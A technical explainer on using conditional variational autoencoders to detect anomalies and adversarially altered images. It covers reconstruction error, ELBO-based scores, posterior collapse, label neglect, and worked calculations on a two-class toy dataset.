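# Conditional variational autoencoders as anomaly detectors: reconstruction error, class labels and adversarial inputs

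## Background: anomalies, autoencoders and adversarial examples

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the input from that list, with a class label supplied at both steps. It can serve as an anomaly detector because a badly rebuilt input probably does not belong to the labelled class. For example, a classifier, which is a model that sorts images into a fixed set of classes, might label a photograph of a cat "dog". A CVAE trained on labelled photographs then rebuilds the image using that label. Because the label "dog" accompanied only dogs in training, the rebuilt image should look more like a dog than the original does, and the difference between the two images should be large. *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) uses this example to explain how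 a CVAE could catch images altered to fool a classifier.

### Ways of falling outside a class

The comparison tests something quite specific, namely whether the photograph is plausible *as a dog*. An image can fail that test in three ways:

- It shows something outside every class in the training data. A bus gets the label "dog" only because the classifier has no "bus" to choose.
- It shows a known class but carries the label of another, like the cat above.
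- It does show a dog, and the label is right, but noise, damage or deliberate editing has changed it.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines an anomaly as a point where the probability density of normal data is at or below some threshold. All three cases can fit this definition, provided "normal" means normal for the given label. The review also distinguishes anomalies from outliers and novelties. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a rare cat breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly created breed is a novelty. The review then drops this distinction because the same methods detect all of them. Much of the literature uses "anomaly" loosely, but here it means an input from outside the distribution that the detector's training data represent as normal.

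Several related research problems mostly concern unknown classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts them by what changes between training and use. New classes appear under semantic shift, while under covariate shift the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Novelty detection looks for semantic shift and gives only a yes-or-no answer. Open-set recognition must flag unknown classes and also classify the known ones correctly. Out-of-distribution detection, in its usual form, is the same problem as open-set recognition but uses different benchmarks. Open-set studies split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and adding the other four for testing, while out-of-distribution studies treat a whole dataset as normal and take anomalies from other datasets.

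A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), keeps this scheme, but not all papers define the terms the same way. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) use "novelty detection" only when there is a single normal class, whereas Yang and colleagues also use it when there are several. Readers therefore can't reliably tell what an experiment did from the name of its task.

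Detecting altered members of the right class falls under what Yang and colleagues call sensory anomaly detection. The cat mislabelled "dog" is harder to categorise, because it is ordinary among all the training photographs and improbable only given its label. The closest established term is "contextual anomaly", which *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* defines through a conditional density $p(x \mid t)$, where $t$ is the context. For example, a daily mean temperature below freezing is normal in Antarctica but anomalous in the Amazon rainforest. In a CVAE, the class label serves as the context.

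An image altered to fool a classifier also receives the wrong label. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, so by itself it should add little to the reconstruction error. If the CVAE detects such an image, the wrong label is probably the main reason.

### Autoencoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ of $n$ numbers into a latent code of $d$ numbers, with $d$ smaller than $n$, and the decoder $h$ turns the code back into $n$ numbers, the reconstruction $\hat{x} = h(g(x))$. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has $n = 784$; its code might have 32 numbers. Training adjusts both networks to lower the reconstruction error, commonly the mean squared error:

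$$\mathcal{L}_R(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

For anomaly detection, the training set ideally contains only normal examples. A new input passes through the encoder and decoder, and its reconstruction error is its anomaly score.

The narrow code, or bottleneck, is meant to prevent copying. A network that copied every input would have zero error on everything, so its error could not be used to detect anomalies. Because the code has too few numbers to store an arbitrary image, the encoder has to rely on regularities in the normal data, such as digits consisting of a few connected strokes on an empty background. An input without those regularities should then be distorted in the reconstruction. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) demonstrates this with an autoencoder trained on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.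 When the test images included one picture of a shoe, it had the highest reconstruction error, 0.062, although a shoe among digits is close to the easiest case of anomaly detection.

Suppose the normal data vary along $k$ independent directions. *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) explains why a bottleneck of $k$ numbers seems the best choice but can still fail. A code with fewer numbers cannot describe even the normal inputs, and each extra number gives the decoder more freedom to represent outliers. However, the shape of the data also matters. For example, points on a circle vary in only one direction, but no continuous map can send a circle to a line without sending different points to the same place. An autoencoder with a one-number code will therefore reconstruct some normal points badly. The paper proposes giving the latent space the same shape as the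 data, which requires knowing that shape in advance.

The approach rests on two assumptions, which Salehi and colleagues state separately. The first is that the autoencoder reconstructs unseen normal inputs about as well as its training inputs, and the second is that it reconstructs abnormal inputs less well. Training directly targets only the first. The formula above includes no anomalies, so it does not penalise reconstructing them accurately. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) argues that a suitable latent dimension prevents an autoencoder from simply copying every input. That is weaker than the second assumption, and Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct some anomalies perfectly even when they lie far from all its training data.

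### What a variational autoencoder adds

A plain autoencoder assigns each input a single code and places no constraint on how the codes are arranged. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which treats the code as random and models how the data arise. First, a code $z$ comes from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Then an input $x$ comes from a distribution $p(x \mid z)$, which the decoder computes from the code.

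Training should make the observed data probable under this account. The probability of an input is an integral over every code that could have produced it,

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and with a neural network as decoder nobody can compute it exactly. The encoder supplies a way round. For each input it outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$, typically a Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the code. This distribution approximates the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, meaning the codes that could have given rise to this particular $x$. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the training objective by writing $p(x)$ as $p(x,z)/p(z \mid x)$, multiplying and dividing by $q(z \mid x)$, and averaging the logarithm over codes drawn from the encoder:

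$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] + D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the first term on the right can never exceed $\log p(x)$. That first term is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Splitting $p(x,z)$ into $p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$ puts it in the form that people use for training:

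$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term of the ELBO is the expected reconstruction log-likelihood. It measures how probable the input is, on average, under the decoder's output for a code drawn from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian of fixed variance, this term is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

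The second part, the KL term, penalises codes whose distributions differ from the prior. When both distributions are Gaussian, it is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, summed over the coordinates of the code. A coordinate with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ adds no penalty, but it also carries no information about the input. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2. Leaving the mean at 0 and narrowing $\sigma$ to 0.1, which makes the code much more precise, raises it to about 1.8. Every detail the model stores therefore adds to the penalty, and training balances accurate reconstruction against a small KL term.

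Drawing a random code inside a network would normally block gradient-based training, because no gradient passes through a random draw. Kingma and Welling solved this by drawing standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ separately and setting $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, so that the gradient reaches the encoder's outputs, $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

The gap between the ELBO and $\log p(x)$ is the encoder's approximation error, so when the ELBO is used for detection, a low value can mean either that the input is improbable or that the encoder approximates the posterior poorly for that input. A CVAE keeps the same two-part objective and makes the distributions depend on the class label.

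### Measuring a detector

A detector of this kind gives each input a score and flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose five normal images have reconstruction errors of 0.010, 0.020, 0.025, 0.030 and 0.060, and four anomalies have errors of 0.040, 0.050, 0.080 and 0.090. A threshold of 0.035 catches all four anomalies but also flags one of the five normal images, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.070 reduces the false positive rate to zero but misses two of the four anomalies.

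The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. The example has 20 such pairs. The anomalies at 0.080 and 0.090 score higher than all five normal images, and those at 0.040 and 0.050 score higher than four each, which makes 18 pairs out of 20 and an AUC of 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 can still miss half the anomalies at the threshold that avoids false alarms, so a paper that reports only the AUC leaves out the error rates a user needs at a given threshold.

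People often fix the false positive rate first. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (2020), for example, sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on normal images, so that about 5% of normal images trigger a false alarm. Yang and colleagues, however, count normal inputs as the "positive" class, so their false positive rate is the share of anomalies that pass as normal. The AUC is the same under either convention.

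### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model makes a mistake on it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea back at least to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, independently found an effective method that uses the model's gradients to find which small changes to the input change its output the most.

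An adversarial perturbation is the altered image minus the original, and most papers limit its size in one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. On a 28 by 28 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 in both norms. The first change is larger in L2 and the second is larger in L-infinity, so limiting a perturbation's size in one norm only loosely limits its size in the other.

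Whether a small change to an image fools a classifier depends on how the change is chosen as well as on its size. Kalaria and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 8.9% of the clean test images. Random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value raised the error rate to 9.4%, while a gradient-based attack with the same limit raised it to 99.2%.

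Four attacks recur throughout the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack behind the 99.2% figure, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back within the permitted perturbation size.
- DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current image and moves towards the decision boundary, looking for the smallest L2 change that alters the label.
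- The Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem that weighs the size of the perturbation against success in changing the label.

An attacker's options also depend on their knowledge of the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the trained parameters.

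These terms become ambiguous when a detector is added to the classifier, since an attacker may know everything about one and nothing about the other. Kalaria and colleagues call an attacker "grey-box" who has the classifier's parameters but no information about the detector, and "white-box" one who has both. Yet elsewhere in the same paper "white-box" means access to the classifier's weights alone. It is clearer to describe attacks by what they try to fool. A detector-unaware attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, also tries to keep the detector's score low. NIST insists on testing defences against strong adaptive attacks, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

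## How a conditional variational autoencoder learns each class

A CVAE trains on pairs consisting of an input $x$ and its true class label $y$. Its objective is the ELBO of an ordinary VAE with the label added to every distribution:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,y)}\left[\log p(x \mid z,y)\right] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid y)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains three distributions:

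- The encoder, $q(z \mid x,y)$, takes the input and the label and outputs a Gaussian distribution over latent codes.
- The decoder, $p(x \mid z,y)$, takes a code from that distribution, together with the label, and outputs a reconstruction. With Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, the scale factor on the summed squared error is $1/(2s^2)$.
- The prior, $p(z \mid y)$, is the distribution of codes for class $y$ before the encoder has seen any particular input. It is usually the same standard Gaussian for every class.

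The left-hand side is the log-probability of the input among members of its own class. This suits a detector, which should not flag a dog as anomalous merely because dogs are rare in the training data. The decoder also receives the label "dog", so the code only needs to describe how this dog differs from other dogs.

The model has two origins, both outside anomaly detection. In *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014) wanted to train classifiers from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In their model, a class label and an independent Gaussian code jointly generate each image. Their bound for labelled data is on $\log p(x,y)$, and subtracting $\log p(y)$ from both sides gives the formula above. After training, they encoded a test digit, kept its code and changed the label, and the decoder produced the other digits in the same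 handwriting.

The name comes from *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015), which used an image as the condition instead of a class label. In one experiment, the model received one quadrant of a handwritten digit and had to fill in the other three. In the supplement, Sohn and colleagues derive the bound in the same way as for an ordinary VAE, and the gap is again the encoder's approximation error, now $D_{KL}(q(z \mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z \mid x,y))$. The paper uses $x$ for the condition and $y$ for the data, the reverse of the notation here.

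### The two-line model

A made-up dataset with two classes is simple enough to calculate everything by hand. Each input has two coordinates instead of 784 pixels. A member of class A is the point $(z, 0)$, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each coordinate. Class B is generated the same way from $(0, z)$. Members of A therefore lie close to the horizontal axis and members of B close to the vertical axis, and the two classes overlap around $(0,0)$.

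The ideal CVAE for this dataset has a code of one number, $z$. Its decoder outputs $(z,0)$ under label A and $(0,z)$ under label B. The ideal encoder also has an exact formula, because each class on its own is a case of probabilistic principal component analysis, an older linear method. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder can match that method exactly. The best code has mean $x_1/1.01$ under label A and $x_2/1.01$ under label B, with a standard deviation of 0.0995 in both cases.

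The point $(1.5, 0.05)$ is an ordinary member of class A. Using the mean of the code and adding up the squared errors of both coordinates gives:

| Label | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (matching) | 1.485 | (1.485, 0) | 0.015² + 0.05² ≈ 0.003 |
| B (mismatched) | 0.0495 | (0, 0.0495) | 1.5² + 0.0005² ≈ 2.25 |

Given label B, the decoder can only output points on the vertical axis, all of which are at least 1.5 from the input.

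The large error of 2.25 arises because the code is too small to describe a point off the line. If the code were larger, the error could disappear. Training used only matching labels, so the model never received a point like $(1.5, 0.05)$ with label B and was never rewarded for rebuilding one badly. Some other detectors do add mismatched pairs to the training.

### One training step

Suppose training on the two-line data has just begun, and the next example is $(1.5, 0.05)$ with label A. The starting weights below are arbitrary.

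1. The encoder takes the point and the label and outputs a mean $\mu = 1.0$ and a standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$.
2. The program draws a noise value, say $\epsilon = 0.4$, and computes the code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon = 1.2$.
3. Under label A, the decoder currently multiplies the code by 0.8 for the first coordinate and 0.3 for the second. The reconstruction is $(0.96, 0.36)$, with a squared error of 0.388.
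4. The program computes the loss, which is the negative of the ELBO. The noise variance is 0.01, so the reconstruction part is $0.388/0.02 = 19.4$, leaving out a constant. The KL term is 0.8.
5. Backpropagation finds how the loss changes with each weight. For the two decoder weights the derivatives are $-64.8$ and $37.2$, so the first should rise and the second should fall.
6. The optimiser moves each weight a small step against its derivative. With a step size of 0.001, the decoder weights become 0.865 and 0.263.

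The same code would now give $(1.04, 0.32)$, with a squared error of 0.28. The decoder weights have moved towards 1 and 0, their ideal values for label A. The encoder's weights change in the same step. A larger $\mu$ would bring the reconstruction closer to the input, while the KL term pulls $\mu$ towards zero. Here the reconstruction term is about 34 times as strong, so $\mu$ rises.

The procedure is the same for images, except that the program sums the loss over a small random batch before each update. Kingma and colleagues used optimisers such as AdaGrad and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight.

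### Three ways to supply the label

The simplest way to condition the autoencoder on a class is to join the label to the input and to the latent code. The label is written as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) did this for MNIST digits. The encoder received 794 numbers, 784 from the image and ten from the label, and the decoder received 20, ten from the latent code and ten from the label.

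*Disentangling and Learning Robust Representations with Natural Clustering* (2019) points out that a label joined to the decoder's input adds a class-specific constant to each unit in the first layer. In a purely linear decoder, this constant could only shift the output. If class A's data lay on a horizontal line and class B's on a vertical one, the label could move A's line up or down but could not turn it into B's. However, most networks use units that output zero when their input falls below some level. A large negative constant switches such a unit off and a large positive one keeps it on, so the label can select which parts of the decoder are active.

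Joining the label to the inputs of the encoder and decoder adds relatively few weights. If their first layers have 500 units each, every additional class adds 500 weights to each network, or a million in total for a thousand classes. But all the classes have to share the remaining layers, which may also need to grow. Training on unlabelled images takes more computation. Kingma and colleagues had to evaluate the model under every possible class for each unlabelled image, so the computation grew in proportion to the number of classes.

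Another option is to give each class its own encoder and decoder weights. Kalaria and colleagues chose this design, so their CVAE is in effect ten separate VAEs, and the label selects which one to run. An earlier defence also used one VAE per class and searched for the best code at test time. Separate networks prevent the decoder from ignoring the label, but they don't guarantee a large error under the wrong label, because a network trained only on dogs may still rebuild cats quite well.

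Because each class has its own weights, the total number of weights grows with the number of classes. The layer sizes in the paper imply roughly a million weights per class, so a thousand classes would need about a billion. Each network also trains only on its own class, so it has to learn about edges and textures from scratch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images across ten classes, which gives each network 5,000. The time needed to check one image under one label does not grow with the number of classes, because only one network runs.

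The label can also enter through the prior. *Latent space conditioning for improved classification and anomaly detection* (Norlander and Sopasakis, 2019) describes a conditional latent space VAE in which each class has its own Gaussian prior, with variance 1 and a class-specific mean $\mu_y$. The KL term then penalises the code's squared distance from $\mu_y$, rather than from zero as in an ordinary CVAE. The decoder receives only the code, and in the implemented version the encoder receives only the image.

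In this design, neither network receives the label, so the reconstruction is the same whichever label one tries, and a wrong label affects only the KL term. Suppose a version of the two-line model has priors centred on 10 for class A and −10 for class B. Under either label, the model encodes the point $(1.5, 0.05)$ as about 11.5 and reconstructs it as roughly $(1.5, 0)$, but the KL term is about 3 under label A and about 230 under label B. Norlander and Sopasakis therefore looked for anomalies among the latent codes instead of using the reconstruction error.

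Each extra class adds only one mean, which has as many numbers as the code, but the classes have to fit into separate regions of the code space. With a code of two numbers for the ten MNIST digits, the 4s and 9s overlapped completely and the 3s, 5s and 7s overlapped in part. Norlander and Sopasakis separated the 4s and 9s by reducing the weight of the reconstruction term to 0.3. With the original weight, a detector that relies on the KL term would have little chance of flagging a 4 labelled "9".

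Two related designs are more complex. Åström and Sopasakis (2024), in *Improved Anomaly Detection through Conditional Latent Space VAE Ensembles*, train several of these models and merge them in latent space, which multiplies the training compute by the number of models. Zheng and Sun (2018), in *Disentangling Latent Space for VAE by Label Relevant/Irrelevant Dimensions*, split the latent code into two parts. One part has a Gaussian prior for each class. The other holds the features that don't depend on the label and has a standard Gaussian prior shared by all classes.

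Class-specific Gaussian priors are useful mainly when the decoder does not receive the class label, because a decoder that receives the label can shift and rescale the code for each class itself.

### When the decoder ignores the label

When the label is joined to the code, the decoder can get information about the class from either one. If the code has enough room to include the class, the decoder can reconstruct inputs well without using the label. Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) warn in *Adversarial Information Factorization* that this can happen when the label vector is small compared with the other inputs.

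Creswell and colleagues tested a conditional VAE-GAN, which is a CVAE with an additional network that makes its outputs more realistic, on photographs of smiling celebrities. The label specified only whether a face was smiling. They encoded each smiling face and decoded it with the label "not smiling", but an independent classifier judged only 22% of the resulting faces to be not smiling. They then added a network trained to predict the label from the code, and trained the encoder to make that network fail. This removed the attribute from the code, so the decoder had to rely on the label, and the share of faces classified as not smiling rose to 98%.

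Both models had the same mean squared error, 0.011, so a low reconstruction error on normal data does not show that a CVAE uses its labels. Rebuilding some images under wrong labels and inspecting the results can show whether it does. The 22% figure probably exaggerates the danger for ordinary classes, because a smile changes a small part of a face, and Creswell and colleagues say that separating whole categories is easier. When Kingma and colleagues redrew digits under new labels, for example, the label worked as intended.

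In the two-line model, label neglect becomes possible when the code has two numbers instead of one, because it can then store both coordinates. The best linear VAE that ignores the label rebuilds $(1.5, 0.05)$ with a squared error of about 0.0009 under both A and B, so it cannot be used to check labels. However, its average error on normal points is 0.0004, compared with 0.010 for the ideal CVAE, so choosing between the two models by reconstruction error would favor the wrong one.

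The full ELBO favours the model that uses the label. Averaged over the data, it is −0.54 for the ideal CVAE and −2.16 for the model that ignores the label, because storing two coordinates makes the KL term larger. This preference may be weak for images. If every class has the same prior, storing which of ten equally common classes an image belongs to adds at least $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, to the KL term. By comparison, the whole KL term averaged about 125 in one of the ordinary VAEs that Lucas and colleagues trained on MNIST. Training could easily fail to remove the extra 2.3, particularly if someone has reduced the weight of the KL term to get sharper images.

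### When every member of a class comes back as the average

A code can also contain too little information. In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs almost the same distribution as the prior for every input, so the code contains almost no information about the input. Collapse may affect only some of the numbers in the code. If it affects all of them, the decoder has only the label to use, and it minimizes expected squared error by outputting the class average, so it reconstructs every handwritten 7 as the same blurred 7.

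One cause of collapse is a decoder that assumes too much noise. If the assumed variance is large, the model can treat real differences between images as noise instead of encoding them. Lucas and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs with 200-number codes on a rescaled version of MNIST. They counted a number as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99% of inputs. About 90% of the numbers collapsed at an assumed variance of 10, 27% at a variance of 1, and none at 0.01. Letting the model learn the variance helped only partly. A model that started at 10 ended at 1.3 but still had 74% of its code collapsed.

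Implementers can assume a large variance without noticing. Adding the plain summed squared error to the KL term amounts to assuming a variance of 0.5. Using the mean squared error instead divides the sum by the number of pixels, which raises the assumed variance to 392 for an MNIST digit, far more than is possible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

In the two-line model with an assumed variance of 0.5, the best decoder under label A rebuilds $(1.5, 0.05)$ as about $(0.76, 0)$, and the squared error rises from 0.003 to 0.55. Once the assumed variance exceeds 1.01, the code collapses completely. Both classes have their average at $(0,0)$, so every point is rebuilt as $(0,0)$ whatever its label, and $(1.5, 0.05)$ has an error of 2.25 under both A and B. The point $(0.3, 0.3)$ is three noise standard deviations away from both lines, but its error is only 0.18, well below the new average of 1.02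 for normal points. The collapsed model would therefore flag unusual members of a class and pass anomalies near the average. Image classes usually have different averages, so the label would still have some effect on their reconstructions, but the same bias would remain.

A condition can make collapse more likely. In *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) found the exact rule for a linear CVAE whose encoder learns its own variance. They first remove from the data whatever the condition can predict. A number in the code collapses if the variance that remains in its direction is less than $\beta s^2$. Here $s^2$ is the assumed noise variance and $\beta$ is a weight on the KL term, equal to 1 in the standard ELBO. The better the condition predicts the data, the less variance remains and the more of the code collapses, until all of it collapses when the condition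 is identical to the data.

Dang and colleagues checked this with linear and nonlinear CVAEs on MNIST, using the bottom-left quadrant of each digit as the condition and the other three as the data. They trained separate models on 1s, 9s and 7s. The 1s had the least remaining variance and the most collapse, and the 7s had the least collapse. If class labels behave the same way, a single noise setting could preserve the differences between 7s while reducing the 1s nearly to their average, and the same reconstruction error would then mean something different for each class.

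Dang and colleagues recommend a smaller $\beta$ or a smaller assumed variance to counter collapse. Both changes reduce the penalty for storing information in the code, including the class, so they can also make the decoder more likely to ignore the label. Cabodevila, Gamallo-Fernández and colleagues (2025), who use a CVAE to generate synthetic patient records in *Improving Cardiac Risk Prediction Using Data Generation Techniques*, write that a larger $\beta$ brings the codes closer to the prior but makes reconstruction less accurate. In the face experiments, Creswell and colleagues raised the KL weight of their improved model from 0.005 to 0.1. The share of faces that correctly stopped smiling rose from 98% to 100%, while the mean squared error nearly doubled, from 0.011 to 0.020.

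## What the reconstruction error measures

Reconstruction error is the distance between an input and its reconstruction. How surprising a given distance is depends on the decoder's assumed noise level. With a Gaussian decoder, the relation between error and likelihood is exact.

### From squared error to log-likelihood

Given a code $z$ and a label $y$, the decoder outputs a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Suppose it treats each of the $n$ features of the input as the reconstructed value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$. One feature then has the density

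$$p(x_j \mid z,y) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

Because the noise is independent, the density of the whole input is the product of $n$ such terms, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(x \mid z,y) = -\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 - \frac{n}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$$

If $s^2$ is the same for every input, the last term is constant, so sorting inputs by squared error gives the reverse of sorting them by $\log p(x \mid z,y)$. In the two-line model, $s^2$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 2, so the log-likelihood is 2.77 minus 50 times the squared error. For the point $(1.5, 0.05)$, it is about 2.6 under label A and −110 under label B.

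The reconstruction error reflects how likely the input is given one code, which the encoder computes from that input. $\log p(x \mid y)$ depends on every code that could have produced the input, weighted by how common each code is in class $y$. An input can therefore have a tiny error and still be very improbable if only an extremely unusual code produces it.

The point $(10, 0)$ is such an input. In class A the first coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1, so a value of 10 practically never occurs. Under label A, the ideal encoder gives this point a code with mean $10/1.01 = 9.90$, and the decoder returns $(9.90, 0)$. The squared error is about 0.0098, while normal points average 0.010. But the KL term is

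$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(9.90^2 + 0.0099 - 1 - \ln 0.0099\right) \approx 51,$$

compared with about 2.3 for the point $(1, 0)$, where $z$ is 1. The decoder has simply extended class A's line far beyond the data. Nonlinear autoencoders can do this too, as Bouman and Heskes showed. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* accordingly links high error to low density only under specific assumptions about the latent structure.

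Nor does the error give the probability that an input is an anomaly. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid e) = \frac{\pi\, p(e \mid \text{anomaly})}{\pi\, p(e \mid \text{anomaly}) + (1-\pi)\, p(e \mid \text{normal})},$$

where $e$ is the error and $\pi$ is the share of anomalies among all inputs. Suppose errors in some high range occur for 1% of normal inputs and 50% of anomalies. If one input in ten is an anomaly, an input with such an error is an anomaly with probability 85%. If only one in a thousand is, the probability falls to 5%. Training on normal data provides neither $\pi$ nor the distribution of errors among anomalies.

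*Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) estimates the missing parts from the errors. Its autoencoder's errors fell into two clusters, so it fitted a distribution to each and converted every error into a probability that the input was normal. This method requires enough anomalies to form their own cluster, and a new kind of anomaly might not fall into it.

### Four scores for the same input

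The raw error is simple to compute. The program encodes the input together with the label, decodes the mean of the code and sums the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction. A difference of 0.1 counts the same on a feature that barely varies as on one that varies a lot, and the error does not reflect how unusual the code is.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that allows for variability. For an ordinary VAE, it works as follows:

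1. The encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of the code.
2. The program draws $L$ codes from that distribution.
3. For each code, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance for every feature.
4. The program computes the density of the original input under each of the $L$ outputs and averages them. It flags the input if the average is below a threshold.

In a CVAE, the encoder and decoder would also receive the label. Most of the benefit should come from the decoder's variance. A difference of 0.1 is five standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.02, but only half a standard deviation for one with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the variance is fixed, the score differs from the squared error only because it averages over random codes.

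For continuous data, the name "reconstruction probability" is misleading because the score is a density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the units. In the two-line model, a perfect reconstruction has a density of about 16, and multiplying both coordinates by ten would divide that by 100. An and Cho argue that thresholds become easier to choose because a 1% probability means the same for any data, but this argument doesn't apply to densities.

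An and Cho also describe the score as an estimate of the expected log-likelihood, the first term of the ELBO, but step 4 averages densities without taking logarithms. One draw with a high density can therefore keep the score high even when another draw's density is very low. For example, if two draws give densities of 10 and 0.001, the average density is about 5, and its logarithm is 1.6, while the average of the two logarithms is −2.3.

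The decoder's variance can also mislead. An and Cho assumed that anomalies would vary more than normal data. *Automated Antenna Testing Using Encoder-Decoder-based Anomaly Detection* (2021), which looked for faults in thermal images, counters that a reconstruction could get a higher probability because its pattern was smaller, even if the residual was not. Its detector uses the reconstruction error instead of the probability.

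Computing the KL term requires only the encoder. The term flags $(10, 0)$, but it misses anything that the encoder discards. Under label A, the ideal encoder discards the second coordinate, so the point $(1, 5)$ has the same KL term as $(1, 0)$ even though it is 50 noise standard deviations from the line.

The full ELBO subtracts the KL term from the expected log-likelihood. For the two-line model, the values are:

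| Point and label | Squared error | Expected log-likelihood | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), label A | 0.0001 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.04 |
| (10, 0), label A | 0.0098 | 1.8 | 51 | −49 |
| (1.5, 0.05), label B | 2.25 | −110 | 1.8 | −112 |

Only the ELBO is low for both the mismatched label and $(10, 0)$. The squared error and the expected log-likelihood detect the mismatched label but not $(10, 0)$. The KL term detects $(10, 0)$, but it is even lower for the mismatched label than for an ordinary point, because under label B the code depends only on the second coordinate, which is close to zero. A CVAE that used the KL term alone could therefore accept mislabelled inputs as normal.

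The ELBO does this well here because the model is ideal. In a trained network, the balance between the ELBO's two terms depends on the assumed variance. With the variance of 392 that plain mean squared error implies for MNIST, a summed squared error of 40 would add only 0.05 to the score, and the KL term would almost entirely determine the score. The encoder's approximation error can also lower the ELBO.

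Experiments have not shown one score to be best overall either. In *Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary VAEs on simulated particle collisions and tried to detect several hypothetical kinds of new physics. For one kind, which produces four leptons, the mean squared error had an AUC of 0.937 and the KL term 0.838. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the mean squared error detected 3.7% of the anomalies and the KL term 1.5%. For another kind, which involves a charged Higgs boson, the KL term detected slightly more at the same rate, 7.3% against 6.9%. On images of particle jets, scores computed from the code often detected more anomalies at that rate, even where their AUC was lower. Which of these scores did best depended on how the pixel values had been rescaled.

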